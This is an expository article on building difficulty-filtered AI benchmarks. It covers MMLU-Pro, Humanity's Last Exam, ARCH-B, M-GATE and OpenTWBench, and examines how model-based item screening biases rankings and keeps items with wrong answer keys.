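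Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe the goal as a search for the subset *S*, with at least *n* items, on which such classifiers do worst:

$$\min_{S,\ |S| \ge n} \ \mathbb{E}_T\left[\text{accuracy on } T \text{ after training on the rest of } S\right]$$

Here *T* is a randomly chosen part of *S*. There are too many subsets to check, so AFLite removes the most predictable items a slice at a time. It recomputes the scores after each slice because an item's predictability depends on which other items are left to learn from.

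They tested the filter on SNLI with an older screening model, which combines the ESIM and GloVe systems, and with RoBERTa. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| | Full SNLI | Random subset | Filtered with older model | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 78.9 | 62.6 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 87.6 | 74.7 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa, second sentence only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 53.6 | 48.5 |
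| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 82.3 | 77.8 |

The random subset is the same size as the one filtered with RoBERTa, so less training data explains only a few points of the drop. Repeating the loop also made the remaining items harder. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered once with a single classifier, RoBERTa still scored 72.1% on what was left.

There is some evidence that the removed items taught shortcuts. On one part of HANS, a test for models that rely on overlapping words, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 46.3% after training on a filtered third of SNLI instead of the whole. But people also scored ten points lower on the most heavily filtered version, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite can remove items that are simply easy. Filtering also left some giveaways, since a model that sees only the second sentence still does better than guessing.

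AFLite needs thousands of items and a small set of possible answers because its classifiers can't learn otherwise, so it can't filter a set of 500 open-ended questions. For sets like that, builders usually run already trained models and check which questions the models miss.

### Keeping the questions that models miss

For MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues ran eight small models (6 to 13 billion parameters) on MMLU and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four of them answered correctly. The models came from only four families, including four versions of Llama 2 and two of Yi. Models from the same family tend to make similar mistakes, so the eight sets of results were not fully independent.

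They then added questions from a science and engineering website and two existing datasets without applying the filter. GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options to bring most questions from four options to ten, which lowers the expected score for guessing from 25% to 10%. Human experts reviewed the result and found 350 incorrect answers among the MMLU questions, along with 1,953 options marked wrong that were right.

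The final benchmark has 12,032 questions. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 72.6% and GPT-4 Turbo 63.7%, although the two had been about a point apart on MMLU. The builders applied the filter and added the new questions and extra options at the same time, so this comparison can't show how much the filter contributed.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used stronger screening models and a stricter rule. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, and they had to try each one on leading models before submitting it. All questions went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. A short-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong. For a multiple-choice question, one model could answer correctly, since that might be a lucky guess.

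The paper's main text states the multiple-choice rule differently, requiring the models to do worse on average than random guessing. The two versions conflict for an image question with five options. If one of the four models gets it right, their average is 25%, above the 20% expected from guessing.

The version in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), gives the number left at each stage:

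| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Attempts to defeat the models | 70,000 |
| Questions that defeated them | 13,000 |
| Candidates after expert review | 6,000 |
| Public questions after final approval | 2,500 |

The builders also kept a private set. The first number counts attempts because contributors could change a question and try again. The organizers encouraged this by offering $500,000 in prizes for the best 550 questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped improve the questions that got through, but did not have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

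The models used for screening still scored above zero, with GPT-4o at 2.7% and o1 at 8.0%, partly because models answer differently from one run to the next. A model with a 10% chance of solving a question will fail a single screening attempt 90% of the time, but it will still have a 10% chance on the next run. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are partly by design and warn against reading much into small changes near zero. The highest score in the *Nature* version is 25.3%, for GPT-5, which is now more than a year old.

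ARCH-B, a benchmark about recognizing buildings, has a looser selection rule and unusually detailed records. A typical question shows a floor plan and asks which of four photographs is of the same building. Parikh and García del Castillo y López (2026) generated 2,200 candidate questions by computer, 200 for each of 11 types. They chose wrong options that looked most similar to the right one, because randomly chosen images had made many questions too easy.

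They ran Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pixtral Large and GPT-4.1 on the candidates and kept the 1,013 questions that at most two of the four answered correctly. Two researchers then reviewed each question. They rejected any with duplicate images, the wrong type of image or no answer that a person could work out. This left 354:

| Screening models correct | Before review | After review | Share kept | Accuracy of other models |
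|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 147 | 33 | 22% | 28.7% |
| 1 of 4 | 256 | 77 | 30% | 41.4% |
| 2 of 4 | 610 | 244 | 40% | 59.0% |

The review discarded almost four fifths of the questions that every screening model had missed, compared with three fifths of those that two models had solved. This suggests that many of the apparently hardest questions were broken. The comparison is imperfect because the reviewers knew how many models had solved each question and the team also balanced the question types.

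The last column shows whether the questions were hard only for the four screening models. Other models also did worst on the questions that all four had missed, so much of the difficulty was shared across models.

The screening results were still noisy. The four screening models originally gave a total of 565 correct answers on the final 354 questions. In the later evaluation, three of those models alone (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Pixtral Large) gave 645. Some of their original failures must have been due to chance or to differences in how the team ran the models.

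### Writing items to defeat a model

Filtering can only select from existing items. For Adversarial NLI, a 2020 dataset with the same kind of task as SNLI, Nie and colleagues instead asked people to write new items that a model would get wrong. Each writer saw a passage and a target answer, such as "contradiction", and wrote a sentence for which that answer would be correct. If the model gave a different answer, other people checked that the target answer was right.

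The writers produced items in three rounds. After each round, the team trained a stronger model, partly on items the previous model had got wrong, and the writers had to write new items to fool it. When Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SNLI and then on each round's training data, it scored 58.5%, 48.3% and 50.1% on the three test sets.

Items written for a benchmark can expose weaknesses that existing collections don't cover. But writers who discover that a model is bad with dates will probably write a lot of items about dates, so the mix of topics reflects what that model gets wrong. The same is true to some extent of Humanity's Last Exam, because its contributors saw how the models answered and could adjust their questions.

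### Comparing models with people

In 2022, Suzgun and colleagues built BIG-Bench Hard by selecting whole tasks instead of single items. They started from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. They dropped tasks that were impractical, for instance because they had too few examples, and kept 23 on which the best earlier model had scored below the average human rater.

An average score on a task is much less noisy than the result on a single item. With 250 examples and a success rate of 50%, the standard error of the average is about 3 points. Few tasks would therefore qualify through bad luck alone. The easy items within a hard task also stay in the benchmark.

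In the earlier results, the models had answered directly. When Suzgun and colleagues prompted models to write out their reasoning first, OpenAI's Codex beat the average human rater on 17 of the 23 tasks. This suggests that many of the tasks had been hard because of how the models were prompted.

GPQA Diamond's builders judged difficulty only by how well people answered the questions. The full GPQA has 448 four-option questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Two other specialists in the same field answered each question, as did highly skilled people from outside the field, who could search the web freely. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the specialists got 65% right and the outsiders 34%, though the outsiders spent over half an hour per question on average. The Diamond subset contains the 198 questions that both specialists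 answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong.

The outsiders' failures show that a question is hard, and the specialists' agreement is evidence that its recorded answer is right. Two people guessing independently would both pick the recorded answer only one time in 16.

The rule for Diamond also excludes any question that was too hard for one of the specialists, so the two specialists scored 100% on it by construction. *Sanity Checks* describes Diamond as the hardest subset of GPQA, but it is better described as a set of questions that require specialist training. Such questions need not be the hardest for models, as NIST's difficulty estimates suggested.

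### Humanity's First Exam

For *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark published on November 24, 2026, Google researchers (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) wanted questions that are easy for people but that leading models still sometimes get wrong. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

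They began with social media posts about elementary mistakes by new models. Using these, public lists of failures and elementary exams, they put together 500 pilot prompts and sorted them into 23 narrow skills. They then wrote new prompts, called seeds, which had to meet three requirements:

- **One skill.** The prompt tests a single skill, so a failure is easier to interpret.
- **At least one failure.** Five models each tried the prompt four times, and at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. The models were GPT-5.5, the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Gemini 3.1, and two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7.
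- **Easy for people.** Reviewers agreed that the task was simple to explain, that people could solve it with common sense or perception, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd.

A total of 321 seeds met these requirements. The final benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families, covering 20 skills. Each family has four closely related prompts built from one seed. A model that gets one version right may fail on another, and a benchmark with only one version of each question would not show this.

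The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also scored whole families in two ways. The lenient score measures whether a model can succeed when it has several chances, and all five models reached 100%. The strict score requires a model to be right consistently across repeated tries and related prompts, and the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

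Some of this gap arises because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of answers. If a model gets 97% of answers right and its errors are independent, it will get four in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. The strict score is still more relevant to someone who wants to automate a task and can't check every answer.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text and symbols.

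The failure requirement is lenient. Even if all five models solved a prompt 97% of the time, they would have a 46% chance of making at least one error in 20 tries. The filter therefore mainly removes prompts that models almost never miss. It still makes the benchmark a poor estimate of how often models fail at simple tasks in daily life, because the builders looked for failures, especially embarrassing ones.

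ARCH-B has the reverse pattern. Non-experts got 35% of its questions right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 83.9%. People found it easiest to match a drawing of a building's facade to a photograph, but the models did best at spotting which of several mixed drawings and photographs didn't belong. Across the 11 question types, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was 0.33, where 1 would mean the same order. Eleven types are too few for a precise estimate, and participants received the same pay however well they did, so some may not have tried hard.

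Difficulty for models and difficulty for people are therefore separate criteria. Builders who filter items with models can't assume that the remaining ones would challenge a person, and filtering with people may keep items that every leading model solves.

### Requiring items to separate models

An item doesn't help compare models if they all fail it or all solve it, so AutoBencher and SSP-Bench also look for differences between models.

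*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) selects topics instead of single items. GPT-4 proposes a topic, such as the Space Race, and writes questions about it using Wikipedia articles. For mathematics, it writes code to compute the answers. Another model then answers the questions without the articles or code, and GPT-4 uses that model's accuracy on each topic to propose harder ones. The method discards topics that few people care about, such as those whose Wikipedia pages get little traffic.

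It then scores the remaining topics on three properties:

$$\text{difficulty} = 1 - \max_m a_m$$

$$\text{separability} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} |a_m - \bar{a}|$$

$$\text{novelty} = 1 - \text{rank correlation}(\hat{a}, a)$$

Here $a_m$ is the accuracy of model *m* on the topic, *M* is the number of models and $\bar{a}$ is their average accuracy. If three models score 40%, 60% and 80%, the difficulty is 20%, because the best model gets 20% of the items wrong. The separability is 13.3 points, the average distance from 60%. To measure novelty, the method predicts the models' accuracies $\hat{a}$ on the new topic from their scores on earlier benchmarks. A topic is novel if the predictions put the models in the wrong order. The method makes its final choice by maximizing a weighted sum of difficulty, separability and novelty.

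This produced about 4,000 questions, on which models made 22% more errors than on existing benchmarks. Gemini Pro was among the best models on existing history benchmarks, but it did worse than some much smaller models on the new questions about the Permian extinction and Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford.

Maximizing novelty is risky because wrong answer keys and very small samples also produce rankings that can't be predicted from earlier benchmarks. The separability term gives some protection, since random results would usually leave the models' scores close together, but a topic with surprising rankings still needs to be checked with new questions.

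*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tests safety, security and privacy, where saturation is also a problem. It reports that average accuracy on widely used safety tests had reached at least 99% in one evaluation suite and 97.5% in another. Its method generates new items and scores each separately. If a share *p* of the models succeeds on an item, its difficulty is 1 − *p* and its separability is *p*(1 − *p*), the same expression as for item information.

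The weight on separability is 5, the highest of any property. If the weight on difficulty were 1, these two terms would add up to

$$(1-p) + 5p(1-p)$$

This sum is 1 for an item that every model fails, peaks at 1.8 when 40% of models solve it, and falls to 1.75 when half do and 0 when all do. The method adds the highest-scoring items one at a time, skipping any that are too similar to those already chosen. It also rewards items that differ from those in existing benchmarks.

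The formula doesn't account for which models solve an item. An item that only the stronger half of the models solves gets the same separability as one that only the weaker half solves, although the second probably has a wrong answer key or some other fault. Educational testers usually also check that people who answer an item correctly tend to do well on the rest of the test.

Deniz and colleagues use three separate groups of models. One provides feedback while the method generates items, the second provides the results used to select them, and only the third is ranked. So no ranked model helps choose its own test, whereas several models that screened items for Humanity's Last Exam and ARCH-B also appear in those benchmarks' results. The groups still share some model families, because older versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen helped select the items and newer versions are ranked.

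### How strict the rules are

The procedures differ in who defines difficulty and in how the builders check the items:

| | Who or what defines difficulty | What gets in | Checks on the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFLite | Weak classifiers using a screening model's representations | Items they can't reliably predict | None built in |
| MMLU-Pro | Eight small models | MMLU questions that at most four solve | Experts check questions, answers and options |
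| Humanity's Last Exam | Four or six leading models | Questions that none solve, or at most one if multiple-choice | Two rounds of expert review, then audits |
| ARCH-B | Four strong models | Questions that at most two solve | Two researchers review every question |
| Adversarial NLI | Writers and a target model | Items that the model gets wrong | Other people confirm the answer |
| BIG-Bench Hard | The average human rater | Tasks on which the best model scored lower | Builders drop impractical tasks |
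| GPQA Diamond | Specialists and skilled outsiders | Questions that both specialists solve and most outsiders miss | The specialists' answers serve as the check |
| Humanity's First Exam | Reviewers and five models | Prompts easy for people, with at least one error in 20 tries | Reviewers judge every seed |
| AutoBencher | A group of models | Topics that are hard, separating and novel | Answers come from sources or code |
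| SSP-Bench | A group of models | Items with the best combined score | Automatic checks before selection |

For the filters that count model failures, it is possible to calculate how strict the rules are. Suppose that every screening model has the same chance of solving an item and that their results are independent. The item would then get through with these probabilities:

| | Each model solves it 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
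|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (short-answer, text-only) | 26% | 1.6% | 0.0001% |
| MMLU-Pro | 99% | 64% | 0.5% |
| ARCH-B | 97% | 69% | 5% |
| Humanity's First Exam (failure requirement only) | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 88% |

Real models tend to fail on the same items, so all six models in Humanity's Last Exam would fail together on more items than these figures suggest. A filter's strictness also depends on which models do the screening. MMLU-Pro and ARCH-B have similar thresholds, but GPT-4.1 might nearly always answer correctly a question that Llama 2 solves 20% of the time.

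## Does selecting items that some models fail distort comparisons between models?

Suppose models A and B each solve 600 of Ledger's 1,000 items. Both solve the same 400, A alone solves another 200, B alone solves another 200, and neither solves the last 200. Ledger's builders want a harder benchmark, so they run A on everything and keep only the 400 items it failed. A scores 0% on these items, while B scores 50% because they include the 200 that only B solved. The models solve equally many of the original 1,000 items, so the whole gap comes from the builders' decision to screen with A instead of B.

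Screening with both models treats A and B alike, but it can still be unfair to or flatter a third. Suppose model C also solves 600 items: 280 of the 400 that A and B both solve, 120 of the 200 that only A solves, 120 of the 200 that only B solves, and 80 of the 200 that neither solves. The three models' scores then depend on the rule:

| Items kept | Number of items | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
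| All | 1,000 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Those that A failed | 400 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Those that both A and B failed | 200 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Those that at least one of A and B failed | 600 | 33% | 33% | 53% |

The rule in the last row is the mildest, since it drops only the items that every screening model solved. Even so, C comes out 20 points ahead. Compared with a screening model that has the same score on the full set, an outsider's advantage under this rule is

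$$\text{advantage} = (1 - r) \times \frac{R}{K}$$

where *R* is the number of items removed, *K* is the number kept, and *r* is the share of the removed items that the outsider would have solved. C would have solved 70% of the 400 removed items, so its advantage is 0.3 × 400/600, or 20 points. An outsider that would have solved all of them would have no advantage.

### Bad luck and lasting bias

A's 0% comes from the same run that the builders used to choose the items, so A could score higher on a new run. If A had a 60% chance of answering each item correctly, it failed these items by chance and would score about 60% the second time. If A always gives the same answers, it would score 0% again.

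Most models are somewhere in between. Suppose A has a 90% chance of solving 625 of the items and a 10% chance of solving the other 375, which still averages 60%. In one run it would fail about 400 items, including about 63 that it normally solves. On a new run it would solve about 90 of those 400, or 23%. The new run removes the part of A's deficit that came from bad luck. B still scores 50%, and the remaining gap of 27 points is a bias that more runs would not remove.

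### Eighteen screening models

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest experiment on this problem. The experiment used each of 18 models in turn as the screening model, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. These models were far smaller than today's, with between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment covered four datasets: MNLI and SNLI, which test whether a model can tell how two sentences are related, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, which are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

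They filtered the validation sets with a version of AFLite, which removes items whose answers weak classifiers can predict. They trained these classifiers only on training items. They then trained all 18 models separately, scored them on every filtered set, and averaged the scores over three training runs and three filtering runs.

Filtering with stronger models generally produced harder test sets. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but no model scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest DeBERTa model. Random guessing would get about a third right. Scores fell less on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most models stayed well above chance.

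The ranking of the 18 models also changed with the screening model. On MNLI and SNLI, filtering with strong screening models greatly reordered the models. On the other two datasets, models that did well on the full set still tended to do well on the filtered sets, but their exact order varied.

Phang and colleagues offer two explanations for this. Filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or the remaining items may be so hard that models are close to guessing and much of their order is noise. The scores on the hardest versions of MNLI and SNLI fit the second explanation, since they all lie between about 35% and 45%. With eighteen models in that range, neighbouring scores are on average only 0.6 points apart. If 1,000 items were left, each score would have a margin of error of about three points, so the order of neighbouring models would be mostly luck. Such a test set is bad for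 ranking models but isn't necessarily unfair to any particular one.

The team compared each screening model's rank on the full set with its rank on the set it had filtered. Nearly all fell several places, apart from the weakest, which had no room to fall. None rose, so noise doesn't explain the drops, because a random reshuffle would have moved some models up.

The same penalty seemed to appear when people wrote items to defeat a model. RoBERTa was the target in the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI. Most models trained only on MNLI and SNLI scored near chance on those rounds, but RoBERTa scored markedly below chance. This is weaker evidence than the filtering experiment because this part of the study included only two models that had served as targets.

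Filtering with stronger models also left items whose answers people agreed on less. Five workers had labelled each validation item in MNLI and SNLI, and at least three had to agree for the item to enter the dataset. The items left after filtering could be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the experiment can't separate the three. Comparisons between models therefore came to depend on the items whose answers people disputed most. In a one-page workshop version, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022) advise researchers to "tread carefully" with these methods.

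### Models that fail alike

The penalty can also affect models that were not used in the screening but make similar mistakes. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, filtered 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examinations for judges to remove those that a model could answer from the options alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 was given each set of options eight times, in random order and without the question. Ovcharov removed the items it got right at least five times, which left 8,128.

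With the question hidden, Haiku then got 20.4% of the kept items right, less than the 25% expected from guessing. The filter had tended to keep items on which Haiku's preferred option was wrong. Ovcharov ran the same test on 12 other models. Eleven of them scored 27 to 42 points lower on the kept items than on a sample of the removed ones, while Haiku scored 60 points lower.

Models that picked the same options as Haiku tended to lose more. The correlation across the 12 models was 0.89, but it fell to 0.58 without Llama 3.1 8B, which answered "A" on 92% of items regardless of the options. With only 11 models left, a correlation of 0.58 could be due to chance.

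The filter also left clues that stronger models could use, because it screened items with one model and mostly removed the clues that model could use. GPT-5.6 got 51.5% of the kept items right without seeing the question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 49.3%.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of language skills, measures bias between model families more directly. Linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages, some with grammatical errors and some without. A sentence qualified only if at least two of five screening models, one each from Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, misjudged it. From the sentences that passed review, the team chose the hardest 100 in each language.

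To check for bias against Meta's models, for example, the team found the sentences that had fooled at least two of the other four screening models. These would have qualified without Meta's model. The team then rescored every model on this subset and compared the change for Meta's models with the average change for the rest. It repeated this for each family:

| Family | Sentences that qualify without it | Family's gain relative to other models |
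|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2,196 of 3,000 | +0.11 |
| DeepSeek | 2,198 | +0.07 |
| xAI | 2,299 | +0.07 |
| Google | 2,405 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2,298 | −0.01 |

The gains are on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The best models score only 0.36, and neighbours near the top of the ranking are mostly within 0.06 of each other, so a penalty of 0.07 can lower a model by several places. xAI's screening model, Grok 4.1 Fast, isn't on the leaderboard, so the entire xAI effect comes from Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3, related models that the linguists didn't use for screening.

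This test somewhat understates how much the builders' choices could matter, because it only removes sentences from the finished benchmark without repeating the final selection of the hardest 100 in each language. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also broke ties in that selection, and the test can't undo their influence.

*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, checked for the opposite problem, that models might benefit from having shaped the data. It compared models from the five families used for filtering with three models from other families. Claude and GPT, two of the filtering families, scored high, but the eight models from the other three filtering families averaged 5.96, against 6.17 for the three models from outside. The paper concluded that there was no systematic advantage. But this comparison can't separate bias from ability, because the three outside models may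 be better or worse in general. The check in M-GATE avoids most of this problem by comparing each model's scores on two sets of items.

### Dropping only the items that every model solves

OpenTWBench, the Taiwanese suite from October 2026, uses the mildest rule in the example with A, B and C. One of its two benchmarks, TW-Formosa-Bench, covers everyday life in Taiwan, including food, transit rules and public figures. Huang and colleagues ran seven models on 2,665 candidate questions and dropped only the 969 that all seven answered correctly, leaving 1,696.

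This rule can't change the order of the seven screening models, because all of them solved all 969 dropped items and so each has as many mistakes as before. The gaps between their percentage scores grow by a factor of 1.57, because the same mistakes are now divided by a smaller total. The wider gaps are not stronger evidence of a difference, since any two of these models still disagree on the same items. Each run now uses 36% fewer items, without losing any information about how the seven compare.

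The rule could still be unfair when a screening model competes with an outsider. To test this, the team left out each model in turn, let the other six choose the items, and scored the one left out. The results cover six of the seven models:

| Model | All 2,665 items | Items chosen without it | Published 1,696 items | Items that it alone failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 83.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% | 17 |
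| gemma-4-31B | 73.9% | 61.3% | 59.0% | 63 |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 70.9% | 56.1% | 54.3% | 53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.1% | 56.3% | 53.1% | 97 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3% | 54.2% | 51.8% | 74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.2% | 52.9% | 46.9% | 191 |

The ranking of the left-out models matched the ranking on the full set almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues report that it matched everywhere, but Nemotron and Gemma-3-27B, which are only 0.2 points apart, swap places.

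The difference between the two middle score columns is the number of points a model loses by being used to screen items. It ranges from 0.8 for Mistral to 6.0 for Llama. Llama loses the most because 191 of the published items were included only because it failed them. A model that wasn't used for screening might well have solved most of those.

The team concluded that the bias was close to zero for models of middling ability because, when each was left out of item selection, it scored within three points of the average of the six models used to select the items. But Gemma-3-27B, which exactly matched that average when left out, had scored about three points below the average of all seven models on the full set. This gap closed because Gemma-3-27B was no longer used to select the items.

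Qwen3.8-27B, which had no part in the selection, shows the same effect. It scored 72.0% on all 2,665 items, compared with 73.9% for gemma-4-31B, but both scored 59.0% on the published items. Gemma's lead of almost two points disappeared, though Huang and colleagues describe the tie as evidence that the ranking survived. Gemma had solved all 969 items that the filter removed and Qwen had solved about 95% of them, so Gemma's whole lead came from those items. By the formula for an outsider's advantage, Qwen gained 0.05 × 969/1,696, or about three points.

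A bias of three points is much smaller than C's 20, mainly because a question that seven models have all solved is usually easy for an eighth as well. The bias wouldn't decide a comparison between Mistral and Llama, but it could easily decide one between models with close scores.

The selected items did not stay at the intended level of difficulty for long. When the team fixed the selection on August 24, 2026, the screening models scored between 46.9% and 74.6%. Huang and colleagues say this range held for about six weeks. By October 14, the leaderboard had 108 models, of which 22 scored above the range, and the best reached 91.6%.

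The benchmark still separated models, however. OpenTWBench's other benchmark has no difficulty filter, yet the rank correlation between the two was 0.97 across the 107 models with scores on both, and 0.89 among the 20 models that scored best on the other benchmark. The filter had therefore not produced an unusual ranking, even after newer models had made the intended score range out of date.

### Agreement with human preferences

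A filtered benchmark could also rank models better than the original if the dropped items add mostly noise. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) tested this by comparing benchmark scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

SMART filtering drops an item as easy if seven models, all from different organizations, answer it correctly and with high confidence. It keeps a random 10% of these easy items. It also removes items that all seven models can answer without seeing the question, and thins out groups of similar items. The table shows how well the scores of 29 models correlated with their Chatbot Arena ratings:

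| Benchmark | Items before | Items after | Correlation, full set | Correlation, SMART | Correlation, random subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 3,530 | 1,097 | 0.783 | 0.845 | 0.774 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 8,000 | 0.764 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 802 | 0.666 | 0.660 | 0.659 |

The correlation improved noticeably only for ARC. It rose very slightly for MMLU and fell slightly for CommonsenseQA. The procedure combines several filters, so even the gain on ARC may not come from removing easy items. Also, Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, which is related to but different from getting exam questions right.

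The results are better evidence that a mild filter does little harm. Filtering changed the order of only about 1% to 2.5% of model pairs, which corresponds to a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.95 to 0.98 between the rankings before and after.

In *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025), selecting difficult texts separated models more clearly than selecting texts at random, and produced a ranking closer to the one from the whole collection. Selecting the texts on which models' scores varied most worked less consistently.

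These results are compatible with the unstable rankings that Phang and colleagues found. In their worst cases, filtering left every model scoring close to chance. SMART filtering and OpenTWBench removed mainly items that nearly every model solved, which left many items that only some models could solve.

### What builders can do about the bias

Screening with models from several developers spreads the penalty among them but doesn't remove it. M-GATE's panel had one model from each of five developers, and three of the five families still did relatively worse. Phang and colleagues suggested combining several screening models or weighting items according to which models had selected them, but did not test either idea. They warned that this would cost more and still favour items with disputed answers.

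When a filter drops only the items that every screening model solves, a larger panel helps because each added model can keep items that only it fails. SMART filtering removed an average of 49.6% of MMLU with random groups of four screening models, and 43.0% with all seven. The items that a larger panel still removes are more likely to be easy for models outside the panel too.

**Leaving screening models out of the ranking** avoids the most direct form of the bias. SSP-Bench does this by selecting items with one group of models and ranking another. But the two Grok models in M-GATE show that other models in a screening model's family can be penalized too. Leaving out whole families would solve this, but if the builders screened with GPT, Claude and Gemini, the leaderboard would lose the models most readers want to compare.

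A less drastic option is to compare two families only on items that would have qualified without either of them. For Google and Meta in M-GATE, these are the sentences that at least two of the other three screening models got wrong. The comparison would have fewer items and a wider margin of error, but neither family would have affected the choice of items.

**Running the screening models several times** helps keep out items that they fail only by chance, but it can make the lasting bias worse. In one version of the example, A solves 625 items 90% of the time and 375 items 10% of the time. If the builders keep the items that A fails in at least three of five tries, only about five of the easier 625 get in, instead of 63 with a single try. But A usually fails almost all the remaining items, so its score on a new run falls from 23% to 11%. Ovcharov's filter used eight tries per item, and Haiku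 still scored below chance.

Testing each model on an item several times is more useful when builders want items of medium difficulty. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) estimates how often each screening model solves an item and compares 15 filters. Some filters keep items whose average success rate across the screening models falls within a set range, the widest being 5–95% and the narrowest 40–60%. Filters that were too narrow left too few items to estimate difficulty usefully.

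Publishing results for every candidate item lets outsiders repeat the selection without a particular model or model family and see whether the ranking changes. OpenTWBench publishes the list of screening models, the selection rule, the date and the difficulty of each item, so others can also choose a harder set when better models arrive. To measure the effect of one model, they need to know which models failed each item, not just how many did.

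Builders can also keep a random sample of the items they drop, as SMART filtering does. If they publish the number dropped, evaluators can estimate a new model's score on the original set by treating the kept and dropped items as two subsets and weighting the model's score on each by the subset's original size. The same weighting corrects for a cap on subsets.

Including a random tenth of OpenTWBench's 969 dropped items would add only 97 questions to each run. Qwen solved about 95% of the dropped items, so its score on those 97 would have a margin of error of about four points. The dropped items make up 36% of the original 2,665, so that error would add only about 1.5 points of uncertainty to Qwen's estimated score on the full set.

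## Are the hardest items hard, or are their answer keys wrong?

A model can fail an item because the item is hard or because its answer key is wrong. A difficulty filter keeps items that models fail for either reason, so it retains nearly all of the faulty items while discarding most of the sound ones.

Suppose 30 of Ledger's 1,000 items have wrong answer keys, and the builders keep only the items that their screening models fail. If the models solve 90% of the 970 sound items, 97 of those remain. If no model ever gives the wrong answer listed in a key, all 30 faulty items remain too and make up about 24% of the 127 items kept. If stronger screening models solve 99% of the sound items, only about 10 of those remain, and about three quarters of the kept set is faulty. A model that answered every question correctly would score about 24% on this second set.

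In general, the faulty share of the kept items is

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m) + (1-e)(1-s)}$$

where *e* is the share of wrong keys in the original pool, *s* is the share of sound items that the screening models solve, and *m* is the share of wrong keys that they match. The example sets *m* to zero, which is too simple. A model can match a wrong key by guessing, by making the same mistake as the question's writer, or by having seen the key in training. If the models match a quarter of the wrong keys, the faulty shares fall from 24% to 19% and from about 76% to 70%.

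An error rate of 3% is not unusually high. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), a study of medical benchmarks, cites earlier work that found an average of at least 3.3% wrong labels across ten common test sets and estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors. At MMLU's rate, if the screening models solved 90% of the sound items, 41% of the kept items would be faulty.

Builders can check items after filtering, as ARCH-B's did, but the hardest questions are also the ones that take reviewers longest to check.

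### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that leading models failed, and its reviewers did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a research group that applies AI to science, challenged the biology and chemistry questions. It used human review and AI analysis and judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading in light of published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

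The organizers, Phan and colleagues, reported lower numbers. After two main rounds of auditing, each on a sample of 200 questions, they estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public questions. For biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed.

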